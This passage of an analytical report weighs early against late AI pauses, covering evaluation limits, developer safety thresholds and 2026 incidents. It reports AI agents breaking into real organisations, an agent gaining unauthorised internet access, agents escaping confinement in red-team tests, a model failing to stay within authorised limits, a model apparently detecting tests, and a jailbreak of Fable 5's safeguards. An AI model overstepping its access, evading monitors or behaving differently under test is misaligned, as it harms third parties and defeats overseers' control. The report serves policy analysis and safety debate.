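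Developers can train a model on the test's tasks to recover any abilities it is holding back. This is easiest when they have correct answers to train on, and hardest for long projects that no one has completed before.

### Tests that run out of range

A test can't measure how far a model's abilities exceed the test's hardest tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or longer.

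Estimates had become very imprecise even before they reached that limit. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That range spans 3.6 doublings, so measurement error alone exceeded a two-doubling safety buffer. The estimates may also be too high. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

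AISI had the same problem. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and the set had no longer tasks to show where the model would begin to fail.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

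So for more than six months, METR's public chart gave no reliable measure of the strongest models' ability. At one doubling every four months, that ability would have roughly tripled in that time, using up most of a buffer of two doublings.

A test on which a model gets perfect scores can still show that a trigger has been reached, as long as the trigger is no harder than the test's hardest tasks. If a developer has promised to halt when a model can complete eight-hour attacks, perfect scores on eight-hour tasks are enough to require a halt. But if the trigger is set above the hardest task, the developer can truthfully say that no test has shown the ability, even if the model has it.

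### What the remedies cost

Monthly tests would leave less time for a new ability to go unnoticed, but METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model, which is a quarter to half of the month. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in about a day if all went well, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to check for cheating. METR's chart in early September still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Testing more often also wouldn't help if testers kept using the wrong settings or tasks that were too easy.

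Developers can also test a model while they are still training it. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview solved a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before, so testing only the earlier version would have missed an important gain. But a half-trained model may do badly only because it has not yet learned to use tools or follow instructions. To learn much from the result, testers would have to give each version some extra training, which uses compute and delays the run.

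Outsiders also need access to models that the public has never seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's progress could look like a single step at Mythos if you count only its public models, but looks like a general acceleration if you include its unreleased ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a safety buffer meant to last eight months would last just over four.

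Four METR researchers took 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach this estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic said competitors could have used it to speed up their own research. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and a government that wanted to order a halt on such evidence would need legal access to it.

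Forecasts can give a warning before anyone trains the dangerous model, but they are often wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. The time horizon of a working week reported in November is close to her 80th percentile, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

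A cautious government could act on the high end of a forecast and pause development when there was, say, a 10% chance that the next model would be dangerous. But Ana and Ben would have to agree on whose forecast to use, which is the disagreement that an if-then halt was meant to avoid.

The remaining remedy is a wider buffer. The table adds up the allowances a cautious developer might make if the ability doubles every four months. The six-month response time comes from the earlier example, and the jump of one doubling is an assumption.

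| Allowance | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, deciding and shutting down | 1.5 | 6 |
| A jump above the trend | 1.0 | 4 |
| A better method found after the test, worth five times the compute | 1.8 | 7 |
| Measurement error (the model is at 66 hours, not 12) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Total | 6.8 | 27 |

A trigger set this low would start the halt more than two years before the expected danger, when the ability was about a hundredth of the dangerous level. That is an early pause, with the drawbacks that supporters of a late one want to avoid. The total is pessimistic because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once, which is unlikely. If the three allowances for error are independent and are combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, the buffer shrinks to 4.7 doublings, or 19 months, which would still make the pause early.

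Supporters of a late pause can answer that a trigger based on benchmarks already has a large safety margin, because models do much worse at real work. Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of OpenAI's internal research tasks only when the tasks are no longer than about 16 minutes, and that projections from benchmarks overstate this length by a factor of 33. That factor is about five doublings, or 20 months at the rate in the table, and would cancel most of the extra caution. METR's November tests also suggest that models do worse at real work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

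This is a good argument for abilities that depend on judgment, such as running a research programme. It is much weaker for hacking, because a computer can check at once whether a break-in has worked, and developers can train models on millions of attempts. The gap between tests and practice didn't protect Hugging Face, one of the real companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. A developer could reasonably use a narrow buffer for automated research and a wide one for cyberattacks, but it would then have to halt when the cyber trigger fired, while its other tests still showed that the other triggers were years away.

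## What developers and governments did when thresholds were reached

Developers had several occasions to apply their own rules in 2025 and 2026. Most involved a threshold that required safeguards before a release. Astra, in August 2026, was the first model that OpenAI thought might have reached a level at which the company's rules could delay training as well as release. The US government intervened twice in June 2026, before it had settled on any threshold of its own, both times over access to finished models.

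### Safeguards that were ready in time

Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model. It applied the safeguards as a precaution. Automatic filters screened for requests for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. Anthropic did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready when the model was.

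The standard had also become easier to meet. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security level no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Someone who read the policy in April would have expected the model launched in May to have this protection, though the old requirement may have been more than any company could meet.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out how it would strengthen safeguards, testing and security, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having reached that threshold, though it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe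 biological harm.

OpenAI also warned in advance that future models could reach its High rating for cyber. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, again as a precaution.

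In these cases the developers acted once they could no longer show that danger was absent, rather than waiting for proof of it, which is how Karnofsky wanted them to use their tests. This partly answers the complaint that an if-then rule lets development continue until someone proves harm. But filters cost far less than a halt, and a company can build them while it finishes training a model, so these cases don't show what a developer would do if the safeguards were months away.

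### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause training if safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

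The change follows the reasoning behind a surgical pause, in which a developer without a lead has no time to pause. It also resembles the exception for close races that METR suggested in 2023.

If two developers are level and both find the same dangerous ability in their newest models, a rule like this doesn't require either to stop, because neither has a lead. This is true even if both would rather stop. A promise to pause if the other does would serve them better, but that is a coordinated pause and needs an agreement between them.

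The new wording was a poor guide to what Anthropic did next. That summer it paused some of its training for several weeks, and it later delayed its next flagship model because it needed better safeguards. The original policy would have required a pause under nearly the same condition. Anthropic was still willing to stop, but it had kept the right to decide each time, so its rivals and the public could no longer count on it to do so.

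### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, only a Critical rating can delay development as well as release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

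On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It told the public the next day. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor every use of the model in which it could act through tools. OpenAI took about a week, while the earlier timing example for an if-then halt allowed three months to analyse results, decide and shut down. A single company that is already worried can evidently respond much faster than that.

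The formal rating came on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it find new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks.

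OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the following test results and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol, and additional filters backed up the refusals. OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat on very hard or impossible hacking tasks by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI began the release on 3 September and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

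The release came 27 days after the first public warning. In that time, OpenAI also restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

Supporters of if-then rules can find a lot to like here. The tests gave a warning, work without the safeguards stopped, and it resumed once they were in place. The safeguards also seem to have been real improvements. But OpenAI wrote many of the new requirements in the same weeks it had to meet them, so nobody outside the company could have said in July what would count as enough. OpenAI then judged for itself that it had done enough. One of the protections it cited was closer monitoring of Astra's written reasoning, a method that had become less reliable.

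### Stops that followed incidents

Developers stopped or held back training at least five times in the second half of 2026. Incidents prompted most of these stops.

| Developer | What prompted the stop | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same attack and Astra's cyber ability | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
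| Anthropic | Its models' breaches of outside organisations | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | An agent that gained internet access in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | A need for better safeguards (no incident) | The main training run of its next flagship | At least six weeks |

The July attack casts some doubt on the idea that evaluations will give the first warning. On 26 June, OpenAI had rated Sol High and not Critical. It explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model could find flaws in two browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. It also said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company.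 Some ran on Sol, and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI still rated Sol High in August, and the rating may be right. The unnamed model may have done the hardest parts, and Hugging Face may not have counted as a well-protected target. The agents also worked as a group, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that they had built their own message board. A test of one model working alone would have missed whatever they gained from working together. Even if the rating is right, a trigger is meant to go off before the harm, and this breach came four weeks before any test suggested a Critical model.

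Another problem with the rules was that a High rating required safeguards before release, but the attack came from inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Customers were therefore using Sol with stronger safeguards than the company's own research agents had. OpenAI's monitoring of research focused on the runs it thought most dangerous and did not cover every run that used tools. According to its technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

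OpenAI then reacted quickly and fairly broadly. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly soon, and decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to test their own defences by attacking them and to extend the monitoring. OpenAI gave priority to safety research, and a significant number of projects were still waiting in mid-August. It reported great cost and delays, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

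Anthropic had similar problems. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. It halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in its own cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to set up fake online identities. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem had apparently lasted longer and spread further than they first thought.

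On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra was released, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI contained it, stopped training its most capable models, and halted most internal use of them.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their confinement and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It said that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, which is a more modest claim than saying the environments were secure, and probably a more honest one.

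The way the pause ended should concern anyone who wants to rely on such pauses. OpenAI did not tell the public that it was training its most capable models again until 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed. Outsiders also could not confirm the repairs. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

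During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI made the decision because of what the model tended to do with abilities that the company had already accepted in its predecessor, not because of a dangerous ability. OpenAI still went on to build and release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

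OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total. If ability doubles every four months and all progress had stopped for those 25 days, OpenAI's models would now be about 13% less capable than without the pauses. The true effect is smaller because other research continued. For someone like Lifland, who thinks that making AI safe will take many years, delays this short matter little, and the value of the pauses lies in what OpenAI repaired during them.

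### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government has acted against a released model even faster than OpenAI acted against its own training. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

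The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could produce the demonstration.

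This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in playing down the finding, but its objection to the government's standard is serious. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model's safeguards impossible to get round, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a law with clear and fair procedures.

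The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models to test their abilities and safeguards before a broad release. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, including by "deemed export", the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

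On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to clear customers first, and Quartz (2026) describes an access list that the government curated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

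The White House denied that it had approved anything. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that companies alone decide when to release their models and that the president's order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing. The text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower. It sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, and says only that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement for developing or releasing models. Powers under other laws are unaffected, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order. OpenAI received its request two weeks later. It had just seen a rival lose its best product overnight and probably did not feel entirely free to refuse.

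### Whether a state can stop a developer within days

The Fable order is good evidence that the US government can halt a release within hours, at least when the developer is an American company that obeys the law. That counts against the argument that a state could never move quickly enough for a late pause. Moving that quickly also had drawbacks, because the order came before Anthropic could respond to the evidence behind it and took 18 days to reverse. The government had not said in advance which safeguards would satisfy it, so the directive, unlike an if-then halt, did not tell the developer how to get it lifted.

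But neither measure required anyone to stop training. Anthropic could continue to develop Mythos 5 and its successors with its American staff, and OpenAI kept testing and improving GPT-5.6 throughout the preview. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed some of Anthropic's research as a side effect, since its staff use its models in their work.

The attack on Hugging Face began two days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, at the end of a review in which the government had spent nearly two weeks controlling who could use the model. The agents responsible were working inside OpenAI, and one of the models they ran on had never been for sale. A government that controls only releases has no control over this kind of risk. It could even increase the risk if developers responded by keeping their strongest models for internal work, where fewer outsiders would see what the models did.

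In a single afternoon, the government could probably write to the handful of American companies that matter and order them to halt training, and after June 2026 few people would expect them to refuse. But export controls govern the sharing of technology and are poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in its own data centre, so the government would need another legal basis. It would also have to check whether the companies had complied, which is harder for training than for a public model. Anyone with an internet connection could see that Fable 5 was gone, but OpenAI's models trained for three weeks in October before the public knew.

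### Safeguards and brief stops, or rules that bent

A supporter of if-then halts can point to steady improvement in how developers acted. They prepared safeguards before they had proof of danger. After the incidents of 2026 they stopped work that earned them money, sometimes when no rule required it, and resumed with tighter security and closer monitoring. OpenAI withheld a finished model because it misbehaved in tests. Two years earlier these commitments were only written promises, and few sceptics would have predicted that companies in a close race would each give up several weeks.

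A critic can conclude from the same events that companies relaxed their rules whenever following them was likely to be burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard a week before it had to meet it, and withdrew its promise to pause before anyone could hold the company to it. OpenAI released its first Critical model two days after announcing the rating. Each company that stopped decided for itself when it had done enough.

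Part of this disagreement is about what the stops were for. In July and September, OpenAI knew roughly what it had to fix, and engineers could do it in weeks. For such problems, the record is encouraging and a late pause looks more practical than it did in 2023. People on both sides worry about a different kind of halt, in which a model is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe. That halt might have to last for years while rivals caught up. No developer has yet had to decide whether to stop in that situation, and Anthropic now says in its policy that it would not stop unless it had a significant lead.

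The order of events supports the critic's case more than the length of the stops does. Tests led to ratings and safeguards, and one test helped keep a large training run on hold. The broad halts to training came after agents had gained access they should not have had. If developers stop mainly in response to incidents, a late pause will start after the first serious harm. That was tolerable in July 2026, when the harm was a break-in at a software company. Supporters of an early pause think the first serious harm from a more capable system could be too large to learn from.

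GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the harder case, because OpenAI could not fix the model's behaviour by securing the systems around it. Tests may not show whether OpenAI has solved the problem in the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, because that model seems to detect tests more often.

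## How political support for a pause changes with time

The companies that stopped training in 2026 did so for weeks at a time, mostly after incidents. A pause lasting years would need much wider support, and people who favour one disagree about how that support will change. Some expect an early pause to use up goodwill that a later one will need. Others expect opposition to a pause to grow for as long as companies keep building.

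### Whether an early pause uses up a later one

People who want to save the pause for later treat the ability to stop as a limited stock, or "pausing credit". The clearest part of it is a developer's lead. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for four will be only two months ahead when it resumes, unless overhang lets it jump forward. It could then pause for at most two more months without losing its lead. Public patience may also run out. A pause costs money, and if nothing dangerous appears while it lasts, voters may decide it was unnecessary and be slower to believe the same people next time.

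An advocate of pausing as soon as possible argued the reverse in June 2026. In the advocate's view, many people withhold support for a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first pause would prove them wrong. It would also make governments and companies build the systems needed to stop, which they should not be using for the first time when everything depends on them. The advocate thinks the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, so people who saw a pause succeed would demand more.

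One reader replied that the main obstacle was instead that few people believed AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that this obstacle was weakening quickly without a pause. The reader also thought that building the machinery for a pause would help even if nobody used it yet.

In the earlier example of AI research assistants, a six-month pause produced six months' worth of safety work before the assistants existed and 18 months' worth afterwards. An early pause therefore loses more safety work than it gains only if it lowers the chance of a late pause by more than 33 percentage points (6 divided by 18). If the assistants speed up research by only 50%, the figure is 67 points (6 divided by 9).

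The stock argument is strong for a company or country acting alone. A company that uses up its whole lead on an early pause can't pause again later, so it should have waited if it had a good chance of stopping at the right time later.

The argument is weaker when rivals stop together, because the agreement holds them back and nobody has to use up a lead to pause. A cap at the level of the strongest existing models would let weaker developers catch up with the leaders, but nobody could lawfully pass them until it ended. Another reader of the June argument made much the same point, saying that people who say "we can only pause for a few months" usually have in mind a developer whose rivals are a few months behind. The reader knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only that long.

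Patience and credibility could still run out during a coordinated pause. A third reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. The reader feared that a pause at a time of low risk would backfire, because powerful interests could point out, probably correctly, that it had achieved little. But if an early pause is as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them, and by about as much, the average damage is close to zero.

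OpenAI halted reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 and again in September, which is some evidence that a first pause need not prevent a second. But these pauses lasted only 25 days in total, so they barely tested how long people would tolerate one.

### The Covid comparison

Governments have more experience with unpopular emergency measures in public health, and the June argument led to a dispute about the lessons of Covid-19. One reader doubted that countries were as well prepared for a pandemic as they had been in 2020. Before then, most people had accepted in principle that drastic measures might be necessary. That agreement broke down once governments imposed them, and opponents have since had years to organise. In this reader's view, using a drastic measure once makes it easier to use again only if people later agree that it was effective, fair and did more good than harm.

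Others answered that lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's daily life, while a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. They also pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that produced vaccines quickly, as something a government could reuse. The public might also react differently to a visibly deadlier disease, just as a second AI pause would probably involve more dangerous systems than the first.

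The sceptical reader conceded that Covid had improved scientific knowledge even if it had damaged public attitudes, but was much less sure how any of this applied to AI. The evidence on attitudes was thin. The sceptical reader relied on a personal impression, while another reader recalled research suggesting that scepticism about science was about as common as before 2020, but had little confidence in it. Still, the exchange shows that the June argument combines two claims, and one could be true without the other, since a first pause could leave governments better able to stop AI but voters less willing to let them.

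The claim that most people would hardly notice a pause is also too strong. They could keep using existing models, but according to the investor's forecast described earlier, a severe two-year pause might sharply cut AI-related share prices, and people with pension savings in those shares would notice.

### A pause that never ends

Another participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate feared that a pause would last too long, and estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

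Governments could halt AI development indefinitely by openly passing a ban, or they could keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Regulators could also set standards so strict that they amounted to a ban. Such strict regulation has been partly blamed for the lack of growth in US nuclear capacity since 1990.

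Governments seemed likely to extend a pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. People who feared for their jobs might also come to support keeping the pause. As overhang grew, governments would expect a larger jump in AI capabilities when they lifted the restrictions, so they would become more reluctant to lift them.

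The participant thought that maintaining such a pause for decades would probably require a world government with intrusive surveillance powers. Countries cannot even agree to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI agreement could gain far more than a tax haven does. A critic replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. The participant was quite uncertain about the merits of a brief pause and mainly opposed campaigning for an indefinite one.

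Fear of this outcome is hard to reconcile with fear that the public will soon lose patience. If pauses tend to persist, an early one may still be in force when the danger arrives, so pausing early does not rule out being paused later. Lifland might welcome a lasting pause because he wants many years of slowdown, while Bostrom would consider it a serious drawback because he counts the people who die while waiting for superintelligence.

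The worry applies more to early pauses than to if-then halts. A halt that starts when safeguards fail a test can end when they pass it, although passing may take years. A pause that begins before anyone can measure the danger has no obvious end, so its designers would have to agree on one in advance.

### Money and rivalry

The other dispute is about what happens to support if nobody pauses. In July 2026, another advocate of stopping as soon as possible argued that human-level AI would be the hardest point at which to stop, because it would be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause intensely. Company leaders would have to choose between a certain loss of profits and a possible catastrophe, which a rival might cause anyway. The advocate did not expect them to judge the risk rationally under that pressure. AI that could replace human labour might also change society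 so much that nobody could rely on plans made beforehand.

The money at stake is already growing quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, compared with a little over $20 billion in 2025.

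During a pause in training, companies could still earn revenue from existing models, but investors have also paid for the stronger models they expect. The more they have invested, the more they stand to lose. Selling shares to the public would expose many more people, including voters, to that loss. OpenAI planned to do so in 2026 but postponed the offering, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

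Revenue also pays for lobbyists and election campaigns. So far the companies have used their influence to support some restrictions as well as to resist others. Amodei wants a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and OpenAI has proposed common safety thresholds for the industry. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as agreeing that it was time to pace development.

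That is a problem for the July argument, because these executives had more to lose in 2026 than ever before. However, they were asking for limits that would also bind their rivals. A company with large revenue loses more if it stops alone and customers leave, but if everyone stops, it keeps its customers and saves the cost of the next training run. So rising revenue makes unilateral pauses harder, but its effect on coordinated ones is less certain. A company can also support pacing in principle but fight a law that would delay its next model.

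Military interest probably grows as models approach the danger level, since armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a halt. A model that can break into well-protected computer systems is valuable to them, even though it is dangerous if a criminal uses it. Its owner would be especially reluctant to stop if a rival country seemed close to building one.

President Trump already opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The public partly agrees. In a September survey of 2,051 US adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most said the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down.

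However, about eight in ten Americans in the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

People are also coming to depend on AI, which might make them less willing to restrict it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. But dislike of AI has grown along with use. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. A pause in development also would not take away the models people already use.

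### Incidents and alarm inside the companies

People who expect support to grow with time point first to warning incidents, meaning harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe. The change among developers in 2026 is good evidence for this view. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if safeguards were not ready. By September, after the summer's breaches, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training, and Amodei was urging the industry to slow down.

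Staff were also speaking out more. More than 1,200 had signed the July statement on pacing. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* collects responses from others in the field. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thought the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and said no single company or country could solve the problem.

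These statements matter because the speakers know the systems well, and a government could use their testimony to justify a halt. They are weak evidence of how most employees feel, since people who are content have less reason to speak publicly. Alarm can also weaken opposition inside a company by leading the most worried employees to leave.

### What the polls of 2026 measure

The incidents had little detectable effect on public opinion. In a February survey, months before the attack on Hugging Face, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, after the incidents and the warnings from executives, 64% said much the same in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing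 too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the sampling error as plus or minus 2.9 points.

Pew recorded 16% of people as unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 75%, so adjusting for this difference does not reveal such an increase in September. In a YouGov (2026) poll in early May, 71% had already said AI was moving too fast. Differences between pollsters could explain all these gaps, and the question would not show whether people who already thought AI was moving too fast had come to feel more strongly. But there is no sign that the summer's incidents persuaded many more people that it was.

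Answers to questions about a pause itself vary widely with the wording. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. Public First, polling for Politico, asked people to choose between a pause to reduce risk and continued development for greater benefits. The Ipsos results in the table come from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

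| Pollster and date | US sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, published in September | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders and Casar proposal | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI is good enough now, so pause; or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
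| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Federal regulation of AI | About two-thirds say too little, 22% about right |

Support for a pause is 20 points higher in the Data for Progress poll than in the Public First poll. Leaving out the undecided reduces the difference to about 12 points. The rest may come from the samples or from the proposal, which someone could support mainly for its ban on superintelligence or its new regulator. Public First also interviewed people within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, when the danger was prominent in the news.

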